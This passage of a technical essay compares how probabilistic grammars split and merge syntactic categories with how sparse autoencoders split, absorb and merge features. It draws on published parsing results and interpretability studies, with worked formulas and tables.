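Their evidence from a real model is less direct. In SAEs for the small language model Pythia-160m, they compared dictionary directions with families of nouns from WordNet, a database of word relations. On held-out families, a measure of how far the directions favoured the parent over its children correlated with the predicted threshold at −0.61 in one layer and −0.91 in another. But they devised this measure after their preregistered one gave a correlation of +0.41, where the theory required −0.6 or below. Adding the parent direction to the model's activations also had exactly the same median effect as adding a child direction. The experiments support a link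 between the SAE and the family as a whole, but provide little evidence about a separate parent feature.

A wider dictionary does not always separate a child concept from its siblings either. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation*, treat a concept as a set of activation vectors. An SAE feature with a ReLU fires on one side of a flat boundary, so a single feature can pick out *apple* exactly only if such a boundary separates all apples from all other fruit. Several features together can enclose a region, but they also fail if some other fruit lies among the apples. This limit comes from what the encoder can express, so it holds whatever the training objective rewards.

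### Testing against known categories

Artificial vectors can show whether an SAE recovers features that the experimenter put there, but not whether a trained network forms such features from text. Jumelet and Zuidema's language models come closer to showing this, because the hidden category behind every word of their training text is known.

Jumelet and Zuidema's part-of-speech classifier had to handle words it had not seen in training, so it could not rely on memorizing each word's usual tag. It could read the tags from about the third of eight layers onward, and its accuracy levelled off after 40 percent of the language model's training. It did worse where the model's word probabilities were further from the grammar's (a correlation of −0.51). Jumelet and Zuidema infer that a model must represent parts of speech to predict well. The correlation is consistent with that view but doesn't establish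 it. Menon and colleagues later found an SAE feature for adjectives, but manipulating it had no visible effect.

The classifier predicted the treebank's ordinary part-of-speech tags. Jumelet and Zuidema give no separate accuracy for the hidden subcategories, which are more interesting here. The generated text was also less predictable than real text. A GPT-2-type model reached a perplexity of 115.0 when trained on the original sentences and 192.8 when trained on the generated ones, so the grammar had lost some of the cues in real sentences.

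If such a model represents "determiner" and each of its subcategories as perpendicular directions, the theory predicts that a sufficiently wide SAE trained on it should learn the subcategories but no feature for "determiner". In a state-split grammar, every determiner has exactly one subcategory, so the general feature would always be active together with exactly one specific feature, which is the arrangement most prone to absorption. The sparsity penalty on each determiner is 2 with separate entries for the two features and 1.41 with a combined entry. A classifier trained directly on the activations would still find the category, so running one beside the SAE would show whether the category was missing from the network or only from the SAE.

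As with grammars, a split in an SAE exists because it improved the training objective, and whether we can name it is weak evidence either way. But the two objectives support different inferences. A split that raises a grammar's likelihood on new sentences has linked a constituent's surroundings to its contents, so it reflects something about the text. A split that lowers an SAE's loss on new activations may reflect a real distinction, a slice of a continuous one, or scatter. Because of the sparsity penalty, the lack of an SAE feature for a general property, or unexplained gaps in one, is not by itself a reason to think that the network lacks the property. Grammar researchers did not have this problem, since their general categories came from the treebank.

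## Experiments that vary the number of categories or features

Extra units can improve both the likelihood and the SAE loss even when they correspond to nothing real, so neither measure is enough to determine how many units a model should have. Researchers therefore train models of several sizes and compare them on a separate measure. In parsing, the F1 score on held-out sentences worked well for this, and early results showed that a grammar can have too many categories.

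### How a correct distinction can make a parser worse

Petrov and colleagues call this problem oversplitting. It is the downside of the tradeoff Johnson described, since finer labels leave fewer examples for estimating each probability. Suppose a category occurs 1,000 times and one of its rules has a true probability of 1 percent. The treebank will contain about ten uses of the rule, enough for a rough estimate. Now suppose we divide the category into sixteen equally common subcategories that all use the rule at the same rate. Each occurs about 62 times, and the chance that a given subcategory never uses the rule is better than even. When that happens, the rule's estimated probability for that subcategory is zero. Since a tree's probability is the product of its rules' probabilities, the parser will reject every tree that needs the rule there.

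The rules also multiply. A rule with one category on the left and two on the right has 16³, or 4,096, versions once each category has sixteen subcategories.

Klein and Manning were especially vulnerable to this because they used plain counts, with no correction for rare events. Their program broke long rules into two-part steps and labelled each intermediate step with the neighbouring phrases it had already produced. One version always recorded the last two neighbours. A second version did so only if the resulting symbol occurred at least ten times. They tried five settings for how much of the tree above a node its label recorded, and the second version scored higher in all five. In the most detailed setting, it reached an F1 of 79.74 with 16,994 symbols, while the first version reached 79.07 with 22,886. The margins were small, at 0.1 to 0.7 points on only 393 sentences.

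That most detailed setting had the best score of any grammar at that stage, but it was poorly suited to further splitting, so Klein and Manning went back to a grammar with 7,619 symbols and an F1 of 77.77 and refined that instead. Petrov (2009), in *Coarse-to-Fine Natural Language Processing*, found the same with automatic splitting. A grammar that started with hand-made annotations was ahead at first, but after six rounds of splitting it was more than 2 points behind one that had started without them.

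Even a linguistically correct distinction may not be worth adding to a grammar of a given size. The treebank's annotators marked the function of many phrases, for example PP-LOC for a prepositional phrase of place and ADVP-TMP for an adverb phrase of time. Parser builders usually strip these labels off. When Klein and Manning left them in, F1 fell from 77.77 to 72.87. They observe that prepositional phrases of place have roughly the same internal structure as other prepositional phrases, so the label divides the data with little benefit. But the time label on noun phrases added 1.07 points by itself once they had also copied it down to the main noun, because it stopped the parser from reading *CNN last night* as one compound.

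### Growing a grammar until the gains run out

Matsuzaki and colleagues trained grammars with 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 subcategories for every category. F1 rose with the number of subcategories, and they expected larger grammars to do better still. They stopped at 16 because the largest models took 15 to 20 hours to train, and both time and memory grew faster than the number of subcategories. They ended each run of EM when the likelihood of a held-out section was no longer improving fast enough. Petrov and colleagues also tried uniform splitting, starting from a barer grammar, and reported scores of 76.1 with two subcategories, 83.2 with four and 87.3 with sixteen.

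Split-merge training could go further because it undid the least useful half of the new splits after each round. Petrov's dissertation gives the sizes and scores for one such series, measured on 1,578 development sentences of up to 40 words:

| Round | Symbols | Rules | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 98 | 3,700 | 64.8 |
| 1 | 147 | 8,300 | 78.0 |
| 2 | 219 | 19,600 | 85.2 |
| 3 | 329 | 52,400 | 87.7 |
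| 4 | 498 | 126,100 | 89.7 |
| 5 | 742 | 298,200 | 90.6 |
| 6 | 1,140 | 531,200 | 91.2 |

The first two rounds added 20.4 points, and the last two added 1.5 while the number of rules more than quadrupled. Parsing these sentences without shortcuts took 52 minutes with the first grammar and almost 27 hours with the last. The gains shrank, but the score never fell, so six rounds did not reach the point where another split does harm on average.

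Smoothing helped to postpone that point. Petrov and colleagues pulled each subcategory's rule probabilities slightly towards those of its category as a whole:

p′ = (1 − α)p + αp̄

Here p is the probability of a rule in one subcategory, p̄ is its average over all subcategories of the same category, and α is a small constant, set to 0.01. In the earlier example, subject noun phrases are pronouns 40 percent of the time and objects 5 percent. The average is 22.5 percent, so smoothing moves the two values to 39.8 and 5.2 percent, which hardly matters. But a probability of zero would become 0.2 percent, and the parser could then use the rule. This may be why the exact value of α made surprisingly little difference.

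Smoothing lowered the scores of small grammars and raised those of large ones. Petrov and colleagues explain that when there are only a few broad subcategories, they behave differently and have plenty of data, so pooling only blurs them. When there are many, they differ less and each has less data, so pooling helps. This kind of smoothing relies on the grammar's record of which subcategories belong together. An ordinary SAE has no such record, so it isn't obvious what its features should be smoothed towards.

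### Sixty-two kinds of proper noun and one comma

After six rounds of splitting, a category could have at most 64 subcategories. In the grammar that Petrov and colleagues describe, proper nouns had 62, adjectives 58, noun phrases 37, verb phrases 32, prepositions and subordinating conjunctions 27, determiners 17, personal pronouns 4, and the comma 1.

Frequency alone did not predict these numbers. Commas are very common, but a second kind of comma would only hurt the rest of the grammar, because every rule containing a comma would exist in two versions with half the examples each. Determiners and conjunctions are also common and do contain real subcategories, but Petrov and colleagues argue that splitting them exhaustively is wasteful before the grammar has begun to model rarer symbols inside verb phrases, where there is more to gain.

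*Optimizing Spectral Learning for Parsing* (Narayan and Cohen, 2016) provides actual frequencies for a German grammar, which can be compared with the counts. It finds subcategories with a spectral method, which uses linear algebra instead of EM's repeated guessing. For each category, the program describes the parts of the tree below and outside each node of that category, and builds a matrix that records how the two vary together. It then breaks the matrix into independent components, each with a singular value that measures its strength. If the trees came from a latent-annotation grammar, the number of non-zero singular values would be the number of subcategories. The method thus directly measures what makes a split worthwhile, a connection between a phrase's surroundings and its contents.

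Real trees do not come from such a grammar, and in a finite sample the small singular values are unreliable. Narayan and Cohen therefore searched for the number of subcategories to give each category. Their program takes the categories one at a time, tries 1, 5, 10 and so on, retrains the grammar for each value, and scores it by F1 on development sentences. It then tries the values within four of the promising ones before moving to the next category. The search is practical because this kind of training needs only one pass through the treebank.

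They tested it on nine treebanks in eight languages. With a fast estimation method that clusters the nodes, tuned counts beat uniform ones on every test set, by 0.7 to 3.0 points. They then reused the same counts with a full spectral method, and scores rose on seven treebanks, stayed level on Polish and fell by 0.3 points on Korean. The gains on the test sentences suggest that the search did not just fit quirks of the development sentences, which was a risk with so many grammars tried. They also contradict the view, common among users of spectral methods, that each category's count can be chosen independently.

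In the German grammar, none of the ten most frequent word-level categories received more than 12 subcategories, while five less frequent ones received 30 or more. Common nouns occurred 68,056 times and had 12 subcategories, while personal pronouns occurred only 4,979 times and had 100. The comma occurred 16,631 times and again had only one.

Personal pronouns have 4 subcategories in the English grammar and 100 in the German one, while common nouns have 56 (for singular nouns alone) and 12. The grammars differ in language, tag set, estimation method and criterion, which was training likelihood for English and development F1 for German. The comparison can't separate the effects of these differences, but the different counts are reason enough not to read 62 as the number of kinds of proper noun in English. In both grammars, the number of subcategories varies widely between categories, and a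 few categories, such as the comma, are extreme cases.

Two other approaches avoid setting a count for each category. Petrov describes a Bayesian alternative, associated with work by Liang and colleagues in 2007, which puts no fixed limit on the number of subcategories but uses a prior that favours grammars with few of them. An additional subcategory has to improve the fit to the data enough to outweigh the prior, and the number can grow with the treebank. The sparse multi-scale grammars that Petrov and Klein introduced in 2008 let the degree of refinement vary from rule to rule. A rule can refer to noun phrases in general where the subcategories behave alike, and to a narrow subcategory where they differ, so how finely NP should be split depends on the rule.

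### Wider and sparser autoencoders

The builder of an SAE chooses one width for the whole dictionary, and training determines how many features each concept gets, so uneven granularity arises without anyone planning it. The first width sweeps were exploratory. In one, Bricken and colleagues saw the base64 feature split into several as the dictionary widened. In *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2024), Templeton and colleagues reported similar splitting in a much larger model, Claude 3 Sonnet. Neither group had a treebank for telling good splits from bad ones.

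Chanin and colleagues used spelling as a small substitute, because every English word has a first letter, a program can check it, and language models know it. They gave the model Gemma-2-2B prompts that listed two words with their first letters, then a third word whose first letter the model had to supply. They recorded the activations on the third word. For each of the 26 letters, they trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads the letter from the activations, and tested it on the 20 percent of words held out from training. The probe shows what information is available to an SAE at that layer.

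They then searched the hundreds of SAEs that Google DeepMind had released for this model as Gemma Scope, with widths of about 16,000 and 65,000. In each SAE, they found the feature whose encoder direction best matched each probe and scored it as a detector of words with the probe's letter. No SAE performed as well as the probes. The result depended heavily on L0, the average number of features active on a token. When L0 was low, the letter features were precise but missed many words, while at high L0 they caught most words but also fired on wrong ones. F1 was highest with an L0 of about 25 to 50 in the first half of the model and 50 to 100 in the second half. Of the SAE results, this is the closest to a grammar's accuracy curve, but Chanin and colleagues caution against inferring an optimal sparsity from it, because the pattern varied from letter to letter.

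In an SAE from the fourth layer, feature 6510 detects words that begin with S, with an F1 of 0.81, but it does not fire on *short*. Feature 1085, which responds to variants of *short*, fires instead. Its direction is only about a fifth as similar to the S probe as feature 6510's, but it fires about five times as strongly, so it contributes a similar amount of "starts with S". When Chanin and colleagues switched off feature 1085, the model's preference for the answer S dropped far more than when they switched off any other feature. After they removed only the part of feature 1085's direction that lies along the probe, switching it off no longer had a significant effect. Feature 1085 was therefore carrying the letter information in place of feature 6510, and the model was using it.

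To count such cases, Chanin and colleagues first had to separate absorption from harmless splitting. In one SAE, the letter L has two features, one for lower-case *l* and one for capital *L*. Each misses half the cases, but together they cover the letter. They trained a probe on the single best feature, then on the best two, and so on up to fifteen, and counted an additional feature as part of a split if it raised F1 by more than 0.03. F1 clearly jumped at the second feature for L but not for N. Such splits were more frequent in sparser SAEs.

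They then took the words that the probe classified correctly but that activated none of the letter's features. They counted a word as absorbed if the feature with the largest effect on the answer had a direction with a similarity of more than 0.025 to the letter probe, and if its effect exceeded the second-largest effect by at least 1.0 on the model's output scale. The absorption rate is the number of absorbed words divided by the number the probe classified correctly.

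Absorption occurred in every SAE tested, including those trained for the study on Llama 3.2 1B and Qwen2 0.5B. The rate rose with width and with sparsity, as the theory predicts, but showed no clear trend across layers. The measure stops working after layer 17 of Gemma-2-2B because by then the model has copied the letter to a later position in the prompt.

The measured absorption rates are probably too low. The thresholds came from inspecting examples, and the measure excludes cases where several features share the absorbed letter or where the letter feature still fires weakly. Simulations suggest that weak firing is common. When Chanin and colleagues let the strength of the general feature vary a little, its learned counterpart still fired on some inputs that had both features, but at 0.22 instead of 1. When the specific feature occurred without the general one 5 percent of the time, it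 fired at 0.67. Checking only whether a feature is on would miss the problem in both cases.

The narrow features in a wider SAE can therefore contain broad ones rather than cleanly replace them. Bussmann and colleagues trained a second SAE on the feature directions of a first, and it broke a narrow feature for Einstein into broad parts such as "German", "physicist" and "starts with E". The last part is the kind of spelling information that Chanin and colleagues found missing elsewhere.

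### A penalty against splitting

If neither width nor sparsity removes absorption, the remaining choice is to change the training objective. *C2R* (cross-sample consistency regularization; Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) keeps the width at 65,536 and adds a penalty computed across many tokens at once.

Suppose a concept is present with strength 1 on 100 tokens. The usual penalty adds up activations, so it is 100 whether one feature covers all the tokens or two features cover 50 each. C2R treats a feature's activations over a batch of tokens as one vector and measures its length, the square root of the sum of squares. One feature covering all the tokens has length 10, while two features covering 50 each have length 7.1, so splitting the concept raises the total penalty from 10 to 14.1.

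Applied to every pair of features, this would also push unrelated concepts together. C2R therefore finds, for each feature *i*, the feature *j* whose direction is most similar, and adds

cos²(i, j) × (‖zᵢ‖ + ‖zⱼ‖)

to the loss, where cos(i, j) is the similarity of the two directions (negative values count as zero) and zᵢ holds the activations of feature *i* over the batch. If the directions are perpendicular, the penalty is zero.

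Suppose that, in the absorption example from the theory section, the general feature is present on 25 tokens in a batch of 100 and the specific one on 5 of those. The usual penalty still favours absorption, but the lengths now add up to less without absorption (7.24) than with full absorption (7.63). Their sum is lowest, at 7.07, when the specific feature takes over about a third of the general one. This follows from a condition that Jin and colleagues state: their proof that the lengths discourage absorption applies only above a certain level of absorption. They found that 88.1 percent of 4,555 absorbed pairs in their SAEs were above that level. Below it, only the cosine factor can push absorption towards zero, so that factor matters more than the theory suggests.

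Jin and colleagues compared SAE designs in repeated runs on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, using the first-letter task. All build on Batch TopK, which fixes the average number of active features over a batch. OrtSAE adds a penalty on similar directions, and Matryoshka SAEs train a series of nested dictionaries. Fidelity measures how well the language model's output is preserved when the SAE's reconstruction replaces the real activations, and a score of 1 means no change.

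| Design | Absorption rate | Features per letter | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Batch TopK | 0.191 ± 0.024 | 1.096 ± 0.072 | 0.9621 |
| OrtSAE | 0.082 ± 0.020 | 1.058 ± 0.022 | 0.9615 |
| C2R | 0.066 ± 0.019 | 1.038 ± 0.024 | 0.9628 |
| Matryoshka | 0.036 ± 0.007 | 1.067 ± 0.036 | 0.9597 |

C2R cut absorption to about a third of the Batch TopK rate without reducing fidelity. Its advantage over OrtSAE is within the margin of error. Matryoshka SAEs absorbed less, but Jin and colleagues rejected them for their lower fidelity, though the difference of 0.003 seems small. The evidence on splitting is weak, because 1.096 features per letter means only two or three extra features across the 26 letters, 1.038 means one, and the intervals overlap.

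They also varied the strength of the penalty. As it rose from 0.1 to 5, absorption fell from 0.193 to 0.059 and fidelity stayed at about 0.963. At 10, absorption was 0.043 but fidelity dropped to 0.952, so they chose 5. C2R reduced absorption from 0.147 to 0.041 on Llama-3-8B and from 0.007 to 0.002 on Qwen3-8B. The two models are the same size but their baseline rates differ twentyfold, so it is hard to name an absorption rate that is acceptable in general.

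### Choosing a width without an overfitting signal

Feature dictionaries, like grammars, divide some categories more finely than others. The letter L has two features, for example, while N has one. Absorption rates also differ between letters, and letter frequency explains the differences poorly. Jin and colleagues found a correlation of 0.30 between the two, which was not statistically significant, and rare letters such as Q and X had rates as low as those of some common letters or lower. A dictionary of a given width can thus be too fine for one concept and too coarse for another, and an average over concepts will hide this. Narayan and Cohen found that the best count for one grammar category depended on the counts for the rest. The same is probably true of features that compete for a limited number of active places.

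The case against oversplitting in grammars rests on scarce data, which a larger treebank would ease, so it does not carry over directly to SAEs. SAE builders can generate activations almost without limit, and more of them do not help with absorption. When Jin and colleagues doubled the training text from 500 million tokens to a billion, the absorption rate rose from 0.199 to 0.215 for Batch TopK and from 0.268 to 0.299 for plain TopK. These are single runs and the increases may be noise, but one would expect the rates to fall if too little data were the cause. The fault lies in the objective, as with the random dictionary in the theory section, so a held-out loss will not reveal it.

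In practice, two measurements take its place. The first is fidelity, which limits how far one may simplify the dictionary. Jin and colleagues chose their penalty this way. The second, applied within that limit, is a test on concepts with known answers, such as first letters, which shows whether features fire where they should. Neither measurement is enough alone. Chanin and colleagues' results imply that one can always lower absorption by using a narrower or less sparse SAE, but that this brings the imprecise features they found at high L0. Readability is a poor substitute for both measurements. Jin and colleagues assessed it by having a language model describe features and then predict from the descriptions where they would fire. In their tests of C2R's components, a version without the cosine factor scored highest, at 0.987, even though its fidelity had collapsed to 0.844.

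Known concepts are scarce for SAEs, as parsed sentences were for grammars. Jin and colleagues compare all the designs in their table on the same 26 letters. If researchers keep adjusting SAEs to lower one absorption score, they may end up with dictionaries that represent spelling well but not necessarily other concepts. Narayan and Cohen could rule out the equivalent problem because they had test sentences that were not used in the search. SAE researchers could run a similar check by choosing the width and penalties on one set of labelled concepts and reporting absorption on another set, from a different domain, that nobody has used for tuning.

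## Tests that merge or remove a category and measure the loss

To test whether a particular split was worth making, researchers can undo it, leave the rest of the model unchanged, and measure how much worse the model becomes. This is more direct than comparing whole grammars or whole dictionaries, which seldom shows whether one split was worthwhile. Petrov and colleagues ran this test for every new subcategory in every round of split-merge training. SAE researchers have several tests with a similar aim, but these tests differ in what they remove and how they define the loss.

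### The merge test for grammars

If NP has two subcategories, each NP node in a training tree has an inside and an outside probability for each one. The inside probability of NP-1, in₁, is the probability that an NP-1 expands into the words below the node. The outside probability, out₁, is the probability of the rest of the sentence together with an NP-1 at that node.

The program computes inside probabilities from the words upward. For each subcategory of a node, it multiplies a rule's probability by the inside probabilities of the two children, and adds up the results over all the rules and subcategories that could apply. It then computes outside probabilities from the top downward, multiplying the parent's outside probability by the rule's probability and by the inside probability of the other child, and again adding up the results. The node must be either NP-1 or NP-2, so the probability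 of the tree is

in₁·out₁ + in₂·out₂

EM's expectation step needs these numbers anyway, because NP-1's share of the node is in₁·out₁ divided by this sum. The merge test reuses them. If p₁ and p₂ are the shares of NP-1 and NP-2 among the noun phrases they cover in the treebank, then merging the two at this node changes the tree's probability to

(p₁·in₁ + p₂·in₂)(out₁ + out₂)

The inside probabilities are averaged because the merged category expands sometimes like NP-1 and sometimes like NP-2. The outside probabilities are added because any rule that could introduce either subcategory can now introduce the merged one.

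Suppose p₁ = 0.6 and p₂ = 0.4, in₁ = 0.02 and in₂ = 0.002, and out₁ = 0.3 and out₂ = 0.01. Before the merge, the tree's probability is 0.006 + 0.00002, or 0.00602. Afterwards it is 0.0128 × 0.31, or about 0.00397. The ratio is 0.66, so the merge lowers the tree's probability by about a third. If both inside probabilities are instead 0.02, the merge leaves the tree's probability at 0.0062, and the ratio is 1.

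A little algebra shows what the loss depends on. The probability before the merge minus the probability after it is

(in₁ − in₂)(p₂·out₁ − p₁·out₂)

The left-hand factor is zero if NP-1 and NP-2 are equally likely to produce these words. The right-hand factor is zero if the surroundings make the two subcategories likely in the same ratio, p₁ to p₂, as in the treebank overall. A split therefore makes a difference only if it links a phrase's surroundings to its contents. This is the condition from the theory section, in a form that a program can check at each node.

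A merge can also make a tree more probable. If we exchange the two outside probabilities in the example, so that the surroundings suggest NP-2 and the words suggest NP-1, the merge makes the tree almost five times more probable. A single node therefore proves little, and Petrov and colleagues multiplied the ratios over all the nodes in the treebank where the category occurs. For the 200 noun phrases in the theory section, the ratio is 0.56 for each of the 40 subject pronouns, 1.29 for each of the 60 other subjects, 4.5 for each of the five object pronouns and 0.82 for each of the 95 other objects. Their product is about one in 300 million, the exact inverse of the gain from the split.

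Merge loss does not depend on how readable the categories are. Merging "pronoun" with "full noun phrase" causes no loss if pronouns are equally common among subjects and objects. The hard-to-name NP-1 from the theory section has the same merge loss as a clean split into subjects and objects.

Some splits that survived the test in real grammars are easy to explain. For inverted sentences, one subcategory usually stands at the top of the tree and ends in a full stop, while the other occurs inside other sentences and has no full stop. Other splits are less predictable, such as the one that separates possessive noun phrases naming people and countries from those naming organizations. Petrov and colleagues attributed this split to context, because people and countries appear more often as possessors within subjects, and organizations more often as possessors within objects.

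### Why Petrov and colleagues removed splits instead of adding them

Choosing the best split by trying each one separately would require a training run for every candidate, because EM must first learn the new subcategories' rule probabilities. By contrast, the inside and outside probabilities give an estimate of the loss from a merge without retraining.

Testing splits one at a time would also miss those that only help in combination. In the grammar that Petrov and colleagues inspected, S-12 is a main clause and occurs only at the top of a tree. It usually contains an NP-8, which often contains a PRP-0, the subcategory of capitalized pronouns such as *He* and *It*. These three subcategories pass down the information that a word begins a sentence. A split between *He* and *he* would gain little by itself if no noun phrase carried that information down to it. Once all the categories have been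 split and trained, removing any of the three stops the information from being passed down, so the test can measure the loss.

The estimate is approximate because it computes the ratio at each node as if all the other nodes kept their separate subcategories, and multiplies the ratios as if they were independent. Petrov and colleagues argue that instances of one category are often far apart in a tree and so interact only weakly. This argument is less convincing for noun phrases, which often sit directly inside other noun phrases, but computing the exact loss for every possible merge would have been too slow.

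Using this test to undo half of the new splits in each of six rounds left 1,043 subcategories instead of the 6,273 that splitting alone would have produced, with no loss of accuracy. At five rounds, merging raised F1 by 1.1 points. Merging also made the later rounds possible, because without it, the grammars reached the limits of time and memory after about four rounds.

Undoing half of the splits is a fixed quota, however, so it doesn't show that exactly half were useless. The test measures the likelihood of the training trees, which a split can raise by fitting chance patterns in them, so the sign of the loss alone would not have been a safe guide to which splits to keep. Petrov reports in his dissertation that, even with merging, a seventh round slightly lowered accuracy without smoothing and did not raise it with smoothing.

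Petrov also found that other criteria sometimes gave slightly smaller grammars but did not affect final accuracy. He explains that if the program wrongly undoes a split in one round, it can learn the same split again in the next.

### What a merge would cost in an SAE

An SAE feature also has two sides, the tokens on which it fires and the direction that it adds to the reconstruction. Suppose we replace two features with a single one, choosing its direction and activations to reproduce their joint contribution as closely as possible. If the two features have the same energy w (the average of the squared activation), the squared error of the best replacement is

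w(1 − a)(1 − d)

Here a is the cosine similarity of the two features' activations over many tokens, and d is the cosine similarity of their directions, with neither negative. This follows from the standard result on rank-one matrix approximation. It is a lower limit because a real encoder may not be able to compute the best activations.

Like the loss in the grammar, the formula is a product of two differences, so a merge loses nothing if either is zero. This parallel is an inference, not a published result, but it makes the published measures of redundancy easier to compare. Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?*, prove that the two differences can disagree completely, even when the reconstruction is exact. Two features can have the same direction and never fire together, or always fire together and have perpendicular directions.

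*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, describes the usual check for duplicate features as computing the cosine similarity of every pair of feature directions. It suggests adding statistics on co-activation, because duplicates tend to fire together. But two features with the same direction are just as easy to merge if they fire on different tokens. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) gives a possible example, in which a punctuation feature splits into features for commas, periods and question marks, leaving none for the broader category that the model may use. If the directions of these features are nearly the same, merging them would restore the category with little loss.

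Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, also count features as redundant when their directions are nearly identical, and they measured this redundancy in hundreds of SAEs. The features that contributed most to the total activation were more redundant and less interpretable than the rest. The ten most frequently firing features supplied a median of 7.8 percent of the activation on a token, and over 30 percent in some SAEs. An average that counts every feature equally will therefore understate the redundancy someone meets when using the dictionary.

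### Removing a feature outright

SAE researchers ablate features more often than they merge them. They subtract a feature's contribution (its activation times its direction) from the language model's activations, run the rest of the model, and measure how much the output changes. By this test, a feature is redundant if the output hardly changes.

Ablating a feature shows how much it matters, whereas merging it with a neighbour shows whether the two needed to be separate. If two features have the same direction but fire on different tokens, merging them causes no loss. Ablating either one removes its whole contribution, because nothing takes its place. The equivalent of ablation in a grammar would be to delete NP-2 and forbid NP-1 from covering its noun phrases.

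A small ablation loss doesn't show that a feature is useless either. *From Correlation to Cause* (2026) tested GPT-2 features that respond to particular names, using the same two-name task as Makelov and colleagues. Ablating one such feature lowered the model's preference for the right name by an average of 0.67 logits (units of the model's raw output scores) on prompts where that name was correct, and had almost no effect on other prompts. Yet the model still chose the right name on 98 percent of prompts after fifteen features were removed at once. The paper concludes that the network has redundant pathways for the task, and that the SAE captures only part of what they carry.

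In other tasks, removing groups of features has much larger effects. *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (2026) selected features that recur in tasks a model learns from its prompt. Removing nine of them reduced accuracy on one task from 100 to 18.4 percent, while removing nine random features with similar activity left it at 93.6 percent on average. The experiment added the SAE's original reconstruction error back to the activations, so the SAE's inaccuracy cannot explain the drop. But the drop ranged from 4.3 to 82.1 percentage points, depending on the task and SAE design.

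When several features share a role, removing them one by one can also give misleading results. *Finding and using interpretable latents in a neutrino foundation model* (2026) trained four SAEs on a physics model that estimates its own error. Removing a family of features had a similar effect in all four, changing the predicted log error by between −0.085 and −0.093. Removing a single member of that family changed it by −0.059 in the reference SAE but by only −0.011 and −0.015 in two others, below the study's threshold for an effect.

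The result of an ablation also depends on the token at which one measures it. By convention, this is the token where the feature fires most strongly. Noël (2026), in *Where You Measure Decides What You Measure*, points out that the place of measurement then depends on the SAE under test. Noël trained six SAEs on Gemma-2-2B from one starting point, changing one training choice in each, so that a feature meant the same thing in all six. In any two of them, only 13.9 percent of features had the same strongest token, which is about four times the rate expected by chance but far too low for a fair comparison.

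Much of the apparent disagreement about a feature's effect came from measuring SAEs at different tokens. On Gemma-2-2B, 7.6 percent of the variance in measured effects seemed to reflect differences between SAEs in the effects of particular features. When Noël measured every SAE at the same tokens, this share fell to about zero, and on Gemma-3-1B it fell from 11.9 to 2.4 percent. The grammar test avoids the problem because it multiplies the ratios over every node where the category occurs, including those where a merge helps.

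### Stitching a wide dictionary into a narrow one

Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, tested features by adding them. Petrov and colleagues had rejected this approach for grammars because each new split needs training, but a wide SAE's features are already trained. In stitching, one inserts a feature from a wide SAE into a narrow one, adding its contribution to the reconstruction. If the error falls, the feature is "novel", meaning that the narrow SAE lacked some of its information. If the error rises, the feature is a "reconstruction latent", meaning that the narrow SAE already represented the same information and the reconstruction now includes it twice.

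The tests used eight SAEs trained on GPT-2 Small, with widths from 768 to 98,304, and two from Gemma Scope. Cosine similarity predicted fairly well whether adding a feature from a wider SAE to a narrower one would reduce the narrower one's error. In GPT-2, features tended to reduce the error if their similarity to every direction in the narrower SAE was below about 0.7. For Gemma, the threshold was 0.4. Of the 1,536 features in one GPT-2 SAE, 657 had no close counterpart in the SAE half its size. Adding all 657, including one that fires on the phrase *make sure*, cut the smaller SAE's error by almost 10 percent.

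The remaining features overlap with the narrow SAE, so Leask and colleagues swapped them in groups. They linked features of the two SAEs whose similarity exceeded the threshold, and replaced each connected group from the narrow SAE with its counterpart from the wide one. Reversing such a swap would undo a split, which makes it the closest equivalent to the grammar test. Swaps almost always reduced the number of active features. Their effect on the error is less clear, since the paper's main text reports that they reduced it on average, while an appendix reports that they generally increase it.

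A feature that increases the error when inserted may still carry new information. Suppose the narrow SAE has a feature for "starts with S" but none for the word *short*, and the wide SAE has a feature that combines the two directions through absorption. On *short*, inserting the combined feature adds the missing specific direction but doubles the general one. If the two directions are perpendicular and equally strong, the size of the error doesn't change, and the combined feature has a cosine similarity of 0.71 with the general one. If the general direction is stronger, the error rises, and the test classifies the feature as overlap even though the narrow SAE had no feature for *short*. This may be why a threshold of about 0.7 worked for GPT-2. It doesn't explain the lower threshold for Gemma, unless several features of the narrow SAE each covered part of the new one.

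### Breaking features into broader ones

Leask and colleagues also found features in the wide SAEs that resembled several narrow-SAE features at once, which feature splitting alone would not produce. They attribute these combinations to the sparsity penalty. Six features are enough to represent three colours and three shapes, but an SAE with nine features, one for each pair such as "blue square", needs only one active feature per object instead of two.

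Merging features in pairs would not undo this. The directions for "blue square" and "blue circle" have a similarity of 0.5, and the two features never fire together, so by the formula above, merging them would lose half the energy of one feature. The nine features can be reduced to six without loss, but only if all nine change together. The grammar test has the same limitation, since it cannot replace the repeated split between capitalized and lower-case determiners with a single split.

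To find such combinations, Leask and colleagues trained meta-SAEs, which are SAEs trained on the directions of a finished SAE. A feature is redundant in this sense if a few broader directions add up to its own. They trained a meta-SAE with 2,304 entries on the 49,152 directions of a GPT-2 SAE. It used an average of four entries per direction and explained 55.47 percent of their variance. It split the rugby feature, for example, into entries for sports activities, sports leagues, Ireland and words starting with R.

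The meta-SAE's entries resembled the features of an ordinary SAE with 3,072 entries, and replacing them with the most similar of those features made the meta-SAE only slightly less accurate. In a test of meaning, a language model given descriptions of a feature's parts picked the right feature from five descriptions 73 percent of the time, against 20 percent for guessing. The features of wide SAEs are thus partly combinations of broader ones, but the meta-SAE left almost 45 percent of the variance unexplained. A network might also use "rugby" as a unit even if its direction is close to a sum of other directions, and the directions alone can't show whether it does.

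### Charging for every extra feature

The grammar test does not penalize an additional subcategory, which is why Petrov and colleagues needed a quota. The minimum description length principle, an older idea from statistics, adds such a penalty. It treats a model as a way to compress data and prefers the model that minimizes the combined length of the model and the compressed data. Merging the subjects and objects in the 200 noun phrases lengthens the description of the treebank by 28 bits, so the split is worth keeping if describing the extra subcategory takes fewer than 28 bits.

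Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024), in *Interpretability as Compression*, proposed this criterion for SAEs. For a fixed reconstruction error, a feature is redundant if the message would be shorter without it. With L0 active features per token, a dictionary of D entries and B bits for each activation, a token takes at most about

L0 × (B + log₂ D)

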